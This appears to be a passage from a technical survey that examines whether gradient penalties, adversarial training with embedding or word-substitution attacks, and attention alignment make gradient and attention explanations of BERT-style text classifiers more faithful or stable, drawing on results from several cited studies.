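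Misclassified texts counteract this. When $p$ is close to 0, the gradient norm is close to the full norm of $w$, so large weights lead to a large penalty if the model gets some training texts badly wrong. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly has few such texts.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a variant that replaces the true label with equal probabilities for every class before taking the gradient. In the logistic model, the gradient's norm is then $|p - \tfrac12|\,\lVert w \rVert_2$. With $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 2$, this is 0.2 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.98 at $p = 0.99$, so high confidence no longer makes the penalty small. In their tests, this variant was slightly less accurate under attack than the ordinary penalty and sometimes made training unstable.

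### Does the model stop using irrelevant words?

The penalty is meant to make the model ignore words that don't matter. It is reasonable to expect this for words unrelated to the label. Responding to such a word enlarges the gradient without improving the predictions, so the penalty pushes the response towards zero.

The penalty may not stop a model from relying on a misleading clue. For instance, a model can lower its loss by using "Posting" to recognise newsgroup posts about atheism, and that reduction can easily outweigh the penalty, which does not distinguish legitimate clues from misleading ones. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a model trained with the penalty can still depend on fragile features tied to a particular class.

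An earlier method does include that information. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, applies a gradient penalty only to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. One could mark "Posting" in the newsgroup texts, but only after noticing the problem. Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), adds that such marks are hard to specify when individual features have no meaning, such as the numbers in a word's embedding.

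Penalising the L2 norm also tends to spread the model's reliance over redundant words. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" always appear together and their weights must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one word gives a norm of 1, while splitting it equally gives a norm of 0.71. The equal split has the lower penalty, so a faithful explanation of the regularised model would highlight more words than before.

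Saturation can also make a gradient small. In the three-word review "Slow, superb film", if the correct label is "positive", the saturated word "superb" accounts for about 0.3% of the penalty and "film" for about 61%, even though "superb" matters most. Training could therefore lower the penalty by saturating more units, which would make gradient explanations worse. In Drucker and Le Cun's networks, however, double backpropagation produced smaller weights and neurons spent more time in their linear region. If this also holds for text classifiers, it is a good reason to expect more useful gradients, but the networks they tested were far smaller than BERT.

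With BERT, the penalty can fall without the predictions changing. BERT normalises its embeddings in the first layer, so doubling all of them leaves the output practically unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to them. Input times gradient stays the same because the two changes cancel. A small learning rate or a penalty on the size of the weights would limit this.

Ross's thesis describes input gradients as "necessarily faithful to the model", since they are the exact slopes of its output. On this view, input-gradient regularisation cannot make gradients more faithful. It could still make them better at predicting how the output responds to larger changes, such as deleting a word.

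### Explaining logits instead of probabilities

A classifier with several classes first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. Each logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$, but the loss and its gradient stay the same.

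Suppose we change a classifier so that it adds 5 to every logit whenever a review contains "film". Its predictions stay the same, but deleting "film" now lowers the logit for "positive" by 5 more than before, so an explanation of that logit may rank "film" first. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a real example in which researchers altered an image classifier. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

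The penalty on the loss gradient cannot prevent this, because $g$ does not affect the penalty. Two models can therefore have the same predictions and the same penalty but completely different explanations of their logits. Explaining the probability or the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because $g$ cancels in both. The score $z$ in the two-class examples is such a difference.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the loss gradient itself can be misleading. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by 10. The penalty does help here, because it increases when such ripples are steep at a training point. It gives less protection on confident predictions, for which the loss gradient is close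 to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random noise from training can then dominate the small gradient that remains.

### A small gradient can still change direction

An explanation is stable if the gradient keeps its direction when the text changes slightly. A small gradient norm does not guarantee this. Suppose two words have gradients of 0.30 and 0.10, and after a harmless edit they have 0.10 and 0.30. If all the model's gradients shrink to a tenth, the values become 0.03 and 0.01 before the edit, and 0.01 and 0.03 after it. The distance between the two sets of gradients falls from 0.28 to 0.028, but the edit still reverses which word ranks higher. A large gradient can also be stable, as in a linear model, where the gradient is the same for every input.

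Curvature penalties aim to limit directly how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which measure this rate of change. If the input changes by a small distance $\epsilon$, the gradient changes by at most about $\epsilon$ times the norm of $H$. Some researchers therefore approximate that norm and penalise it during training.

This is not enough either, as Joo, Jeong and colleagues, in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, show. Multiplying a model's scores by a small constant shrinks the Hessian and the gradient together and leaves the relative sizes of the attribution scores exactly as they were. Joo and colleagues instead measure the angle between the gradients at two nearby points, using half of one minus their cosine. For a small change this quantity is at most roughly

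$$\frac{\epsilon \,\lVert H \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert}.$$

The gradient norm is in the bound's denominator, so lowering it loosens the bound unless the curvature falls at least as fast. Input-gradient regularisation could therefore make explanations less stable, although a looser bound doesn't mean they will be.

Joo and colleagues penalise both the angle and the distance between gradients at randomly chosen nearby points. On two image datasets, their models' explanations were much harder to manipulate than those of earlier methods, with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues use one loss term to keep the gradient small and another to align it with an explanation taken from an adversarially trained model. Their image classifiers resisted attacks better than classifiers with a penalty on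 gradient size alone. Neither result establishes that the explanations are more faithful.

### The evidence from images

The claim that the penalty makes models easier to interpret comes largely from Ross and Doshi-Velez. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. The regularised models resisted adversarial examples made to fool other models well, but seemed vulnerable to examples made specifically to fool them.

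Ross and Doshi-Velez then asked 11 people to look at images of digits that an attack had altered until a model mistook them for a chosen target digit. People thought the target was the most plausible reading for 2.0% of the handwritten digits altered to fool an ordinary model, and for 16.4% of those altered to fool the regularised model. Based on people's answers, 41.8% of the regularised model's mistakes on handwritten digits were "reasonable", against 26.0% of the ordinary model's. On house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. Neither of these last two differences reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.07 and 0.08). A mistake also counted as reasonable if the person could not recognise any digit in the image, which makes the measure hard to interpret.

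The participants judged altered images, not attribution scores. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradients themselves by eye. The regularised models' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense to them, but they write that they "cannot make any quantitative claims". This is evidence that the explanations are plausible. Smoother gradients could reflect a model that uses better evidence, but nobody tested whether they described the model's behaviour more accurately.

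Srinivas and Fleuret ran such a test on small photographs in 100 classes. Penalising the gradient norm, apparently that of the logits, lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The penalised model did better than the ordinary one but, as they acknowledge, it may simply have been more tolerant of altered images.

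To rule out the possibility that the penalty had changed only the size of the gradients, the researchers used each model's gradients to choose pixels and tested every choice on the same ordinary, unpenalised network. The penalised model's gradients identified that network's unimportant pixels better than the network's own gradients did. The penalty must therefore also have changed how the gradients rank pixels. But the test measures how well one model's gradients describe another model, so it is stronger evidence that the penalised model's gradients pick out pixels that matter for the task than that they explain the penalised model itself.

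### A test on text

Li and colleagues use the penalty within a larger method called REGEX. They also trained versions of BERT with parts of the method removed, and two of these versions differ only in whether they include the penalty. In both, the model's attention was also trained to match its attribution scores. The table shows the two versions' normalised results on sentences from film reviews. Higher values are better on both measures.

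| Attribution method | Sufficiency, without → with penalty | Comprehensiveness, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 → 0.27 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Scaled attention | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
| Attention | 0.43 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Input × gradient | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.24 |

Sufficiency fell for every method and comprehensiveness rose slightly, so the raw scores don't show clearly whether the explanations became more faithful. The scores for random attribution moved in the same directions, which suggests that the penalty mostly changed how the classifier responds to altered texts in general. Relative to random attribution, the methods improved very little. DeepLIFT's lead stayed at 0.04 for sufficiency and 0.05 for comprehensiveness, and the largest improvement in any method's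 lead was 0.04.

The gradient penalty seemed to have a much larger effect in a model that also used virtual adversarial training, which penalises the largest change in the model's output near each input. Adding the gradient penalty to that model raised DeepLIFT's sufficiency from 0.32 to 0.71 and its comprehensiveness from 0.28 to 0.52, while the scores for random attribution rose by only 0.07 and 0.03. But input times gradient's lead over random attribution rose only from 0.17 to 0.19 for sufficiency and did not change for comprehensiveness. It is odd that a penalty on gradients helped DeepLIFT so much more than input times gradient.

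Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training may depend on each other, but they also mention random variation and the unfamiliar inputs that the sufficiency test creates. They don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, and the comparison covers only one dataset. Their version of the penalty also includes the norm of the model's weights, so some of the effect may come from smaller weights rather than smaller gradients.

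## How does adversarial training on text change a model's explanations?

Adversarial training alters each training text to raise the loss as much as possible within some limit, then trains the model on the altered text. For very small changes to the embeddings, this has almost the same effect as penalising the input gradient. Real attacks usually make larger changes, and many replace whole words, so we need separate evidence of how training on them affects explanations.

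### Moving embeddings or replacing words

Text is harder to attack than images because tokens are discrete. An attacker must either move the embeddings to points that correspond to no word, or replace words and search through the combinations. A text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For 20 words with 10 substitutes for each, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

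Moving the embeddings avoids this search because the attacker can follow the gradient. Training then has two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(e + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower that worst loss. The usual way to approximate the inner part is projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random $\delta$ and repeats the step

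$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert \nabla_\delta L \rVert}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it gets too long. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used 40 steps on small images, which makes each update roughly 40 times as expensive as in ordinary training.

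In the three-word review "Slow, superb film", one such step with $\epsilon = 0.5$ moves "film" by 0.39, "slow" by 0.31 and "superb" by only 0.03. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.77 to 0.40. The attack barely moves "superb", the most important word, because its gradient is nearly zero. A word-replacement attack could instead swap "superb" for a milder word with $u = 0.3$, which lowers the probability to 0.46. The two attacks therefore expose different weaknesses, and training on them would change the model in different ways.

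A linear model shows why training against small changes might move attribution scores onto the words that matter. Let $z = \sum_j w_j x_j$ be the score for the correct class, and let the attacker change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. The worst score is then

$$\sum_j w_j x_j - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature that usually has the value 1 keeps 90% of its contribution under attack. A feature that usually has the value 0.05 does more harm than good under attack, so its best weight is zero. Adversarial training therefore removes the weak feature and keeps the strong one, and a faithful explanation of the new model would give high scores to fewer features.

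This argument has two limits for text. The features here are the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a model can ignore some of a word's 768 numbers and still rely on the word. The training would also keep a strong but misleading clue, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

The limit $\epsilon$ is also hard to interpret for BERT, because the model can appear more resistant just by enlarging its embeddings, which can also lower the gradient penalty.

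### Virtual adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to calculate the loss. Virtual adversarial training measures how much the model's own prediction changes, so it also works on unlabelled text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after a change $r$:

$$D(r) = \sum_c p_c(e) \log \frac{p_c(e)}{p_c(e + r)}.$$

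$D(r)$ is zero when the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. The training loss is the usual loss plus the largest value of $D(r)$ over all $r$ with $\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon$.

The attacker cannot simply follow the gradient from the original text, because $D$ has its minimum at $r = 0$ and its gradient there is zero. The first term that matters is the second-order one,

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

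where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. This is largest when $r$ points in the direction that $H$ stretches most, its leading eigenvector. Power iteration finds that direction by taking a random direction $d$, multiplying it by $H$, rescaling the result to length one and repeating. For a 27-token text in BERT, $H$ has about 430 million entries, but one never needs to write them down. For a small number $\xi$,

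$$H d \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi},$$

so each multiplication takes one forward and one backward pass.

With two classes there is a simple formula for the result. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $z$ its score, then

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, (\nabla z \cdot r)^2.$$

The worst direction is the gradient of $z$ itself, and a single multiplication finds it from almost any starting point. The worst divergence is $\tfrac12 \epsilon^2 p(1-p) \lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$. Input-gradient regularisation penalises $(1-p)^2 \lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$, so for small changes the two methods differ only in a constant and in how they depend on the model's confidence:

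| Probability of the correct label | Gradient penalty, $(1-p)^2$ | Virtual adversarial training, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

Virtual adversarial training still has some effect on confident, correct predictions, where the gradient penalty almost disappears. However, it treats confident mistakes the same way as confident correct answers, so it can make a wrong prediction more stable. Like the gradient penalty, it doesn't specify which words should have the largest gradients.

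### Training on word substitutions

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, replaces words and avoids searching every combination. The attack has three parts:

1. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, using the sum of absolute values.
2. Go down the ranking and replace each word with a neighbour from a set of word embeddings in which synonyms lie close together.
3. Reject any replacement that changes the part of speech, or that a small language model rates as too different in meaning.

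Training adds the loss on the successful attacks to the loss on the original texts, with equal weight. In each pass over the data, Yoo and Qi generate attacks equal in number to 20% of the training set. Ranking words by their gradients makes the attacks fast enough for this. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler, an earlier attack that ranks words by deleting them one at a time.

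This ranking is a plain-gradient explanation. If it places an important word too low, as it does with "superb" in the three-word review, the attack may rarely replace that word, and training may do little to change how the model uses it.

Adversarial training with synonym swaps trains a model to give the same label to texts that differ only in their synonyms. A model that had learned to respond to "superb" but not to "magnificent" would be trained to respond to both, so its explanations should depend less on the exact choice of word. But the training could also encourage the model to rely on words that the attacker cannot replace. For example, a director's name has no synonym, so a classifier can still use it as a clue when other words are swapped.

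A2T made the models harder to fool. The success rate of A2T's own attack against BERT on long film reviews fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, and TextFooler's fell from 85.0% to 66.0%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 94.0% to 94.5%.

### Are the explanations more faithful?

Among the researchers who ran these text experiments, only Yoo and Qi measured faithfulness. They used LIME to explain predictions on 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets, with 1,000 altered copies per text. They then deleted the top-ranked word, the top two, and so on up to the top ten, and averaged the drop in the probability of the correct label. This average is a version of AOPC, so higher values indicate more faithful explanations. The values appear to be in percentage points.

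| Test texts | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T with BERT's own suggested words | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Film-review sentences | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

For BERT, A2T raised AOPC on all three datasets, but only the increase on long film reviews was large. The variant that chooses substitute words from BERT's predictions for a masked word lowered AOPC on the other two datasets. These predictions fit the sentence but can change its meaning, so some of the training texts probably had the wrong label.

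The RoBERTa results are hard to believe. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT, but a fault in the test seems more likely. The sentences have only about 20 words, and RoBERTa classified 87.5% of them correctly, so deleting up to ten well-chosen words should lower its confidence by far more than 0.01 points. A BERT model trained on texts translated into German and back also had an oddly low AOPC of 0.39 on the sentences, while every other BERT model had more than 32.

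That leaves three comparisons for BERT, one of which shows a sizeable difference. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but don't report how much AOPC varied between runs. They also don't report AOPC for deleting randomly chosen words, so it's possible that A2T just made BERT more sensitive to any deletion. AOPC also may not be comparable between two different models.

The evidence from images is also mixed. Bhusal and colleagues trained image classifiers on three datasets and tested plain gradients and integrated gradients by removing the top-scoring pixels. After adversarial training, the faithfulness score rose in three of the six cases, for example from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It fell by 0.01 in two cases and didn't change in the other. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, a much larger drop than in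 Yoo and Qi's models.

The same researchers asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient explanations on a five-point scale. Explanations from the adversarially trained models averaged 2.99 for giving enough information and 3.08 for trust, compared with 2.08 and 2.02 for ordinary models. These ratings measure plausibility, which therefore improved much more clearly than faithfulness did.

### Do explanations stay the same when words change?

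Most of the text studies measure stability instead. Chen and Ji argue in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) that a model can classify a text and its altered copy correctly for different reasons, and that ordinary adversarial training does nothing to discourage this. In one of their examples, an attack changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". An adversarially trained LSTM classified both sentences as positive, but the most important word for its prediction was "treat" in the first and "is" in the second.

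Chen and Ji compared integrated-gradients explanations of original and altered texts using Kendall's $\tau$, the measure of rank agreement that Jain and Wallace used. They tested four kinds of model on four datasets with two attacks. The table shows $\tau$ for BERT under the TextFooler attack. FLAT is Chen and Ji's training method.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
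| Long film reviews | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| News topics | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Question types | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Adversarial training raised $\tau$ in 14 of the 32 combinations, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. For the LSTM and a convolutional network, it raised $\tau$ in ten of 16 cases and lowered it in three. But for BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, it raised $\tau$ in only four of 16 and lowered it in nine.

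The drop is surprising because a faithful explanation should usually change when the prediction changes, and the adversarially trained models changed their predictions less often. On news topics, BERT classified 30.7% of the altered texts correctly after adversarial training, up from 11.8%, but $\tau$ fell from 0.39 to 0.25. The attack may explain part of the drop, because it searches for new substitutions against each model and may have to change more words to fool a more robust one, which would make the explanations differ more.

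FLAT adds a direct constraint on how the model uses synonyms. It learns one importance score $\phi$, between 0 and 1, for every word in the vocabulary. During training, $\phi$ is the probability that the model gets to see the word at all, and afterwards the model multiplies the word's embedding by $\phi$. The training loss includes the penalty

$$\gamma \sum_{i:\, x_i \ne x'_i} \left| \phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i} \right|,$$

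which pushes the scores of a replaced word $x_i$ and its substitute $x'_i$ towards each other. A second term encourages the model to concentrate on a few words.

FLAT had a higher $\tau$ than ordinary training in all 32 combinations. The penalty on synonyms also made the predictions more robust to attack. For an LSTM on film-review sentences, accuracy under attack was 17.8% with both extra terms, 10.0% without the penalty and 8.4% with neither term.

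But the method depends on how good the attacker's synonyms are. "Treat" and "cure" can be synonyms as verbs, but not as nouns in a film review. A model that gives the two words equal importance there is more stable, but its interpretation of the sentence isn't obviously better. Chen and Ji did not test whether the explanations predict how deleting the words changes the model's output, so their results don't show that faithfulness improved.

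In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) studied the stability of explanations for medical text, where a misleading explanation could do harm. They fine-tuned models on cancer abstracts, patients' drug reviews and hospital discharge summaries. Their attack replaces up to 5% of the words (0.5% in the long discharge summaries) with words that are likely in context according to a language model. It selects replacements that change the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class.

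They compared ordinary training, adversarial training with A2T adapted to medical vocabulary, and a method called FAR. FAR finds altered texts that change the integrated-gradients scores, then trains the model to keep their scores close to the original ones. The table shows the cosine similarity between explanations before and after an attack for the three methods, in that order. A value of 1 means that the relative sizes of the scores did not change.

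| Attribution method | Cancer abstracts | Drug reviews | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.67, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.35, 0.44, – |
| DeepLIFT | −0.09, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.36, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.12, – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06, 0.46, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.86 | 0.00, 0.00, – |
| Attention | 0.66, 0.74, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.76, – |

Adversarial training improved stability in 11 of the 12 cases, though the gain was often small compared with the spread of the results, typically 0.1 to 0.3. The improvement was more consistent than in Chen and Ji's tests of BERT, possibly because Ivankay and colleagues only compared texts with the same predicted class. FAR did better still, but it lowered the F1 score on the cancer abstracts from 0.82 to 0.73, and there are no FAR results for the discharge summaries.

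FAR rewards the model for keeping its explanation stable, so the model could in principle learn to do so even when the evidence it relies on changes. Attention also became more stable, although FAR did not train it directly, which suggests that the models did become more stable internally. Ivankay and colleagues state that stability was the only aspect of faithfulness they tested.

A model's explanations can also look more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training on images produced sparser explanations that changed less when they added noise to the image. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, a measure of sparsity rose from 0.49 to 0.68, but "relative output stability" worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). Relative output stability worsened in all six combinations of dataset and attribution method.

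Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's logits. Bhusal and colleagues take the worse values to mean that explanations can fluctuate while the output hardly changes. That is a real concern, but adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, so the ratio can get worse even when the explanation has become steadier. Smoothing the network's internal values during adversarial training lowered the ratio again in all six cases, with little loss of sparsity.

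### Does the benefit extend to attention?

Virtual adversarial training can also target attention directly. In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) perturb attention scores, which the model converts into attention weights, rather than embeddings. They use one gradient step to find the perturbation that most changes the prediction, then train the model to resist it. A second version builds the perturbation from the differences between words' attention scores. It rescales these differences so that the perturbation is still useful when the model attends to all the words almost equally.

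Kitada and Iyatomi report that, on six datasets, the trained attention weights agreed better with the words annotators had marked as evidence and correlated better with gradients. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility. Correlation with gradients is at best indirect evidence of faithfulness, because two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong.

They also report clearer attention, meaning larger differences between words. This is to be expected, because a model can resist small perturbations by exaggerating the differences in attention, whether or not the favoured words matter more. If two words have equal attention scores, each has a weight of 0.5, and raising one score by 1 increases its weight to 0.73. If one score is already 5 higher than the other, its weight is 0.993, and lowering that score by 1 reduces the weight only to 0.982.

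Training the model to keep its prediction the same when attention changes may even make attention less faithful. Jain and Wallace argued that attention fails as an explanation partly because very different weights can produce the same prediction. Kitada and Iyatomi's training encourages this, at least for small changes in the weights.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that attention benefits from the training that stabilises gradients. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained image classifiers from scratch and measured how far an attack could rotate their gradient explanations, on a scale from 0 to about 2. Adversarial training lowered this from 0.61 to 0.21 for a convolutional network and from 0.11 to 0.08 for a transformer, the type of network that BERT also is. A penalty on the input gradient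 lowered it to 0.11 and 0.08. Raising the learning rate alone lowered it to 0.10 and 0.07 with no extra computation, so anyone comparing training methods needs to check that the learning rate isn't responsible for the difference.

According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, these gains often don't carry over to attention, because the softmax function forces the weights to add up to one. They prove that the largest possible shift in the weights under attack grows as the layer becomes able to concentrate its attention more. An attacker can change the weights very little if the layer can only produce nearly equal ones, but may be able to move most of the weight from one word to another if the layer can put almost all of it on a single word. A higher learning rate makes such concentration easier, so it can make gradients more stable and attention less stable in the same model. When Mehrpanah and colleagues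 replaced softmax with a form of attention that doesn't force the weights to a fixed total, raising the learning rate made attention more stable too.

The proof is limited because it counts every pattern of weights that the layer can produce, whether or not a small edit to the input could produce it. It also assumes a fixed number of tokens, whereas texts vary in length. In the medical experiments of Ivankay and colleagues, adversarial training made softmax attention slightly more stable on all three datasets, raising cosine similarity by 0.06 to 0.08. They fine-tuned models pretrained on large amounts of text, and their attack could replace only a few words. The obstacle that Mehrpanah and colleagues describe may therefore matter less for a fine-tuned text classifier than for an image model trained from scratch, although none of these studies tested that directly.

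## Does aligning attention with attribution scores or human highlights help?

Unlike input-gradient regularisation and adversarial training, attention alignment specifies which words should get high scores. It gives every word of a training text a target score and penalises the model when its attention weights differ from the targets. The targets can come from an automatic method, such as integrated gradients, or from the words that annotators highlighted as evidence. Researchers call training on human highlights explanation regularisation, and some apply it to gradient-based scores instead of attention.

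### The alignment loss

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the general loss as

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \, S\big(E(x),\, t\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss, $E(x)$ contains the model's own scores for the words of text $x$, $t$ is the target and $S$ measures the distance between them. The scores must be differentiable and cheap, because training recomputes them for every batch. Attention weights meet both conditions.

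Suppose a classifier's attention on "slow", "superb" and "film" is 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and the target comes from integrated gradients. The integrated-gradients scores in the earlier example were −0.92, 1.93 and 0.20. Attention has no negative weights, so we drop the minus sign and divide by the total, which gives 0.302, 0.633 and 0.066. A common choice for $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

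$$0.30 \log\frac{0.30}{0.302} + 0.20 \log\frac{0.20}{0.633} + 0.50 \log\frac{0.50}{0.066} \approx 0.78.$$

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the excess attention on "film". If training moves the attention to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

If an annotator highlights "slow" and "superb", the target is 0.5 for each of those words and 0 for "film". The divergence above is infinite because it divides by the target for "film". Ferreira and colleagues use the mean absolute difference, which is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)/3 = 0.33 here.

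### Matching the target without changing the evidence

Training attention to match integrated gradients gives no reason to expect attention to become more faithful than integrated gradients. A perfect copy would have the same errors, and an imperfect copy would add its own, which would cancel the original errors only by chance. The training can still reduce the compute needed to produce explanations. However, if the target scores come from an earlier version of the model, they describe that version, and the new model may work differently.

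A model can also match the target without changing which words it relies on. A simple attention layer passes on the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the encoder's vector for word $i$. Suppose training replaces each weight $\alpha_i$ with the target $t_i$ and the encoder multiplies each vector by $\alpha_i / t_i$. Then

$$\sum_i t_i \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{t_i} h_i\right) = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i,$$

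so the layer's output stays the same. In the example, the vector for "film" becomes 7.6 times as long and the vector for "superb" shrinks to about a third. If the encoder does this for every text, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, including on texts with words deleted. BERT normalises its vectors, which restricts this kind of rescaling, but its lower layers can move information from one position to another instead.

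Whether this is a problem depends on the target. If the target describes the model correctly, attention becomes a better explanation even though the model's evidence stays the same. If the target is a set of human highlights, attention can fall on sensible words while the model still relies on others. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful, like the ones Pruthi and colleagues deliberately produced with their classifier of surgeons' biographies.

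### Keyword scores as the target

Li and colleagues train attention to match attribution scores as part of REGEX. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) instead takes its target for attention from TextRank, a keyword-finding method. TextRank links tokens that occur close together, here within a window of four words, and gives a token a high score if it is linked to other high-scoring tokens. Training penalises the divergence between these scores and the attention in BERT's last layer.

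TextRank uses neither the classifier nor the label, so its scores cannot be a faithful explanation of the classifier. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a review leaves every score the same, although the correct label may change, provided that each word is a single token and would appear only once. In "Slow, superb film", all the words fall within one window, so they get equal scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras hope that using the scores as a target will draw attention to informative words that fine-tuning would neglect.

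They removed tokens in order of score, 5% of the text at a time, until the prediction changed. The table shows the average fraction removed, and lower values are better. "Aligned" means trained with the TextRank target.

| Dataset | Random scores, ordinary model | Attention, ordinary → aligned | Integrated gradients, ordinary → aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
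| News topics | 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.57 |
| Clinical trials | 0.51 | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| Tweets | 0.54 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.50 → 0.45 |

Across four attribution methods, the fraction fell in 19 of 20 cases, with little change in accuracy. Integrated gradients improved on all five datasets although it was not trained to match anything, so the training probably changed more than the attention weights. But the aligned models might also change their predictions more easily when any words are missing. Testing random scores on the aligned models would help separate these explanations, but the comparison includes random scores only for the ordinary models. Chrysostomou and Aletras also chose $\lambda$ from three values by taking the one that gave the lowest fraction on validation data, which gives the aligned models a small advantage.

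In another test, they trained new classifiers on only the words with the most attention. On film-review sentences, classifiers trained on the top 20% of words reached an F1 of 0.87 with words from the aligned model and 0.83 with words from the ordinary one. Aligning attention with equal scores for every word gave 0.82, so the TextRank scores themselves helped. A similar gain appeared on tweets but not on the other three datasets. This test shows that the selected words are informative about the label, but not that the original model used them.

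### Scaling attention without a target

The same two researchers also tried to reduce the mixing of information between words. In Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, the model learns a score $s_i$ for each word in the vocabulary, independent of context, and uses it to scale the attention:

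$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_i \, h_i.$$

The model learns $s_i$ without a target to match. In the simplest version, $s_i$ is the sum of the numbers in the word's embedding, multiplied by one weight. The model learns this weight from the classification task, much as a linear classifier learns one weight per word.

Raw attention now leaves out part of each word's weight, since the model multiplies $\alpha_i$ by $s_i$. Scaled attention includes both, because by the chain rule

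$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_i} = \alpha_i \, s_i \left(h_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial c}\right).$$

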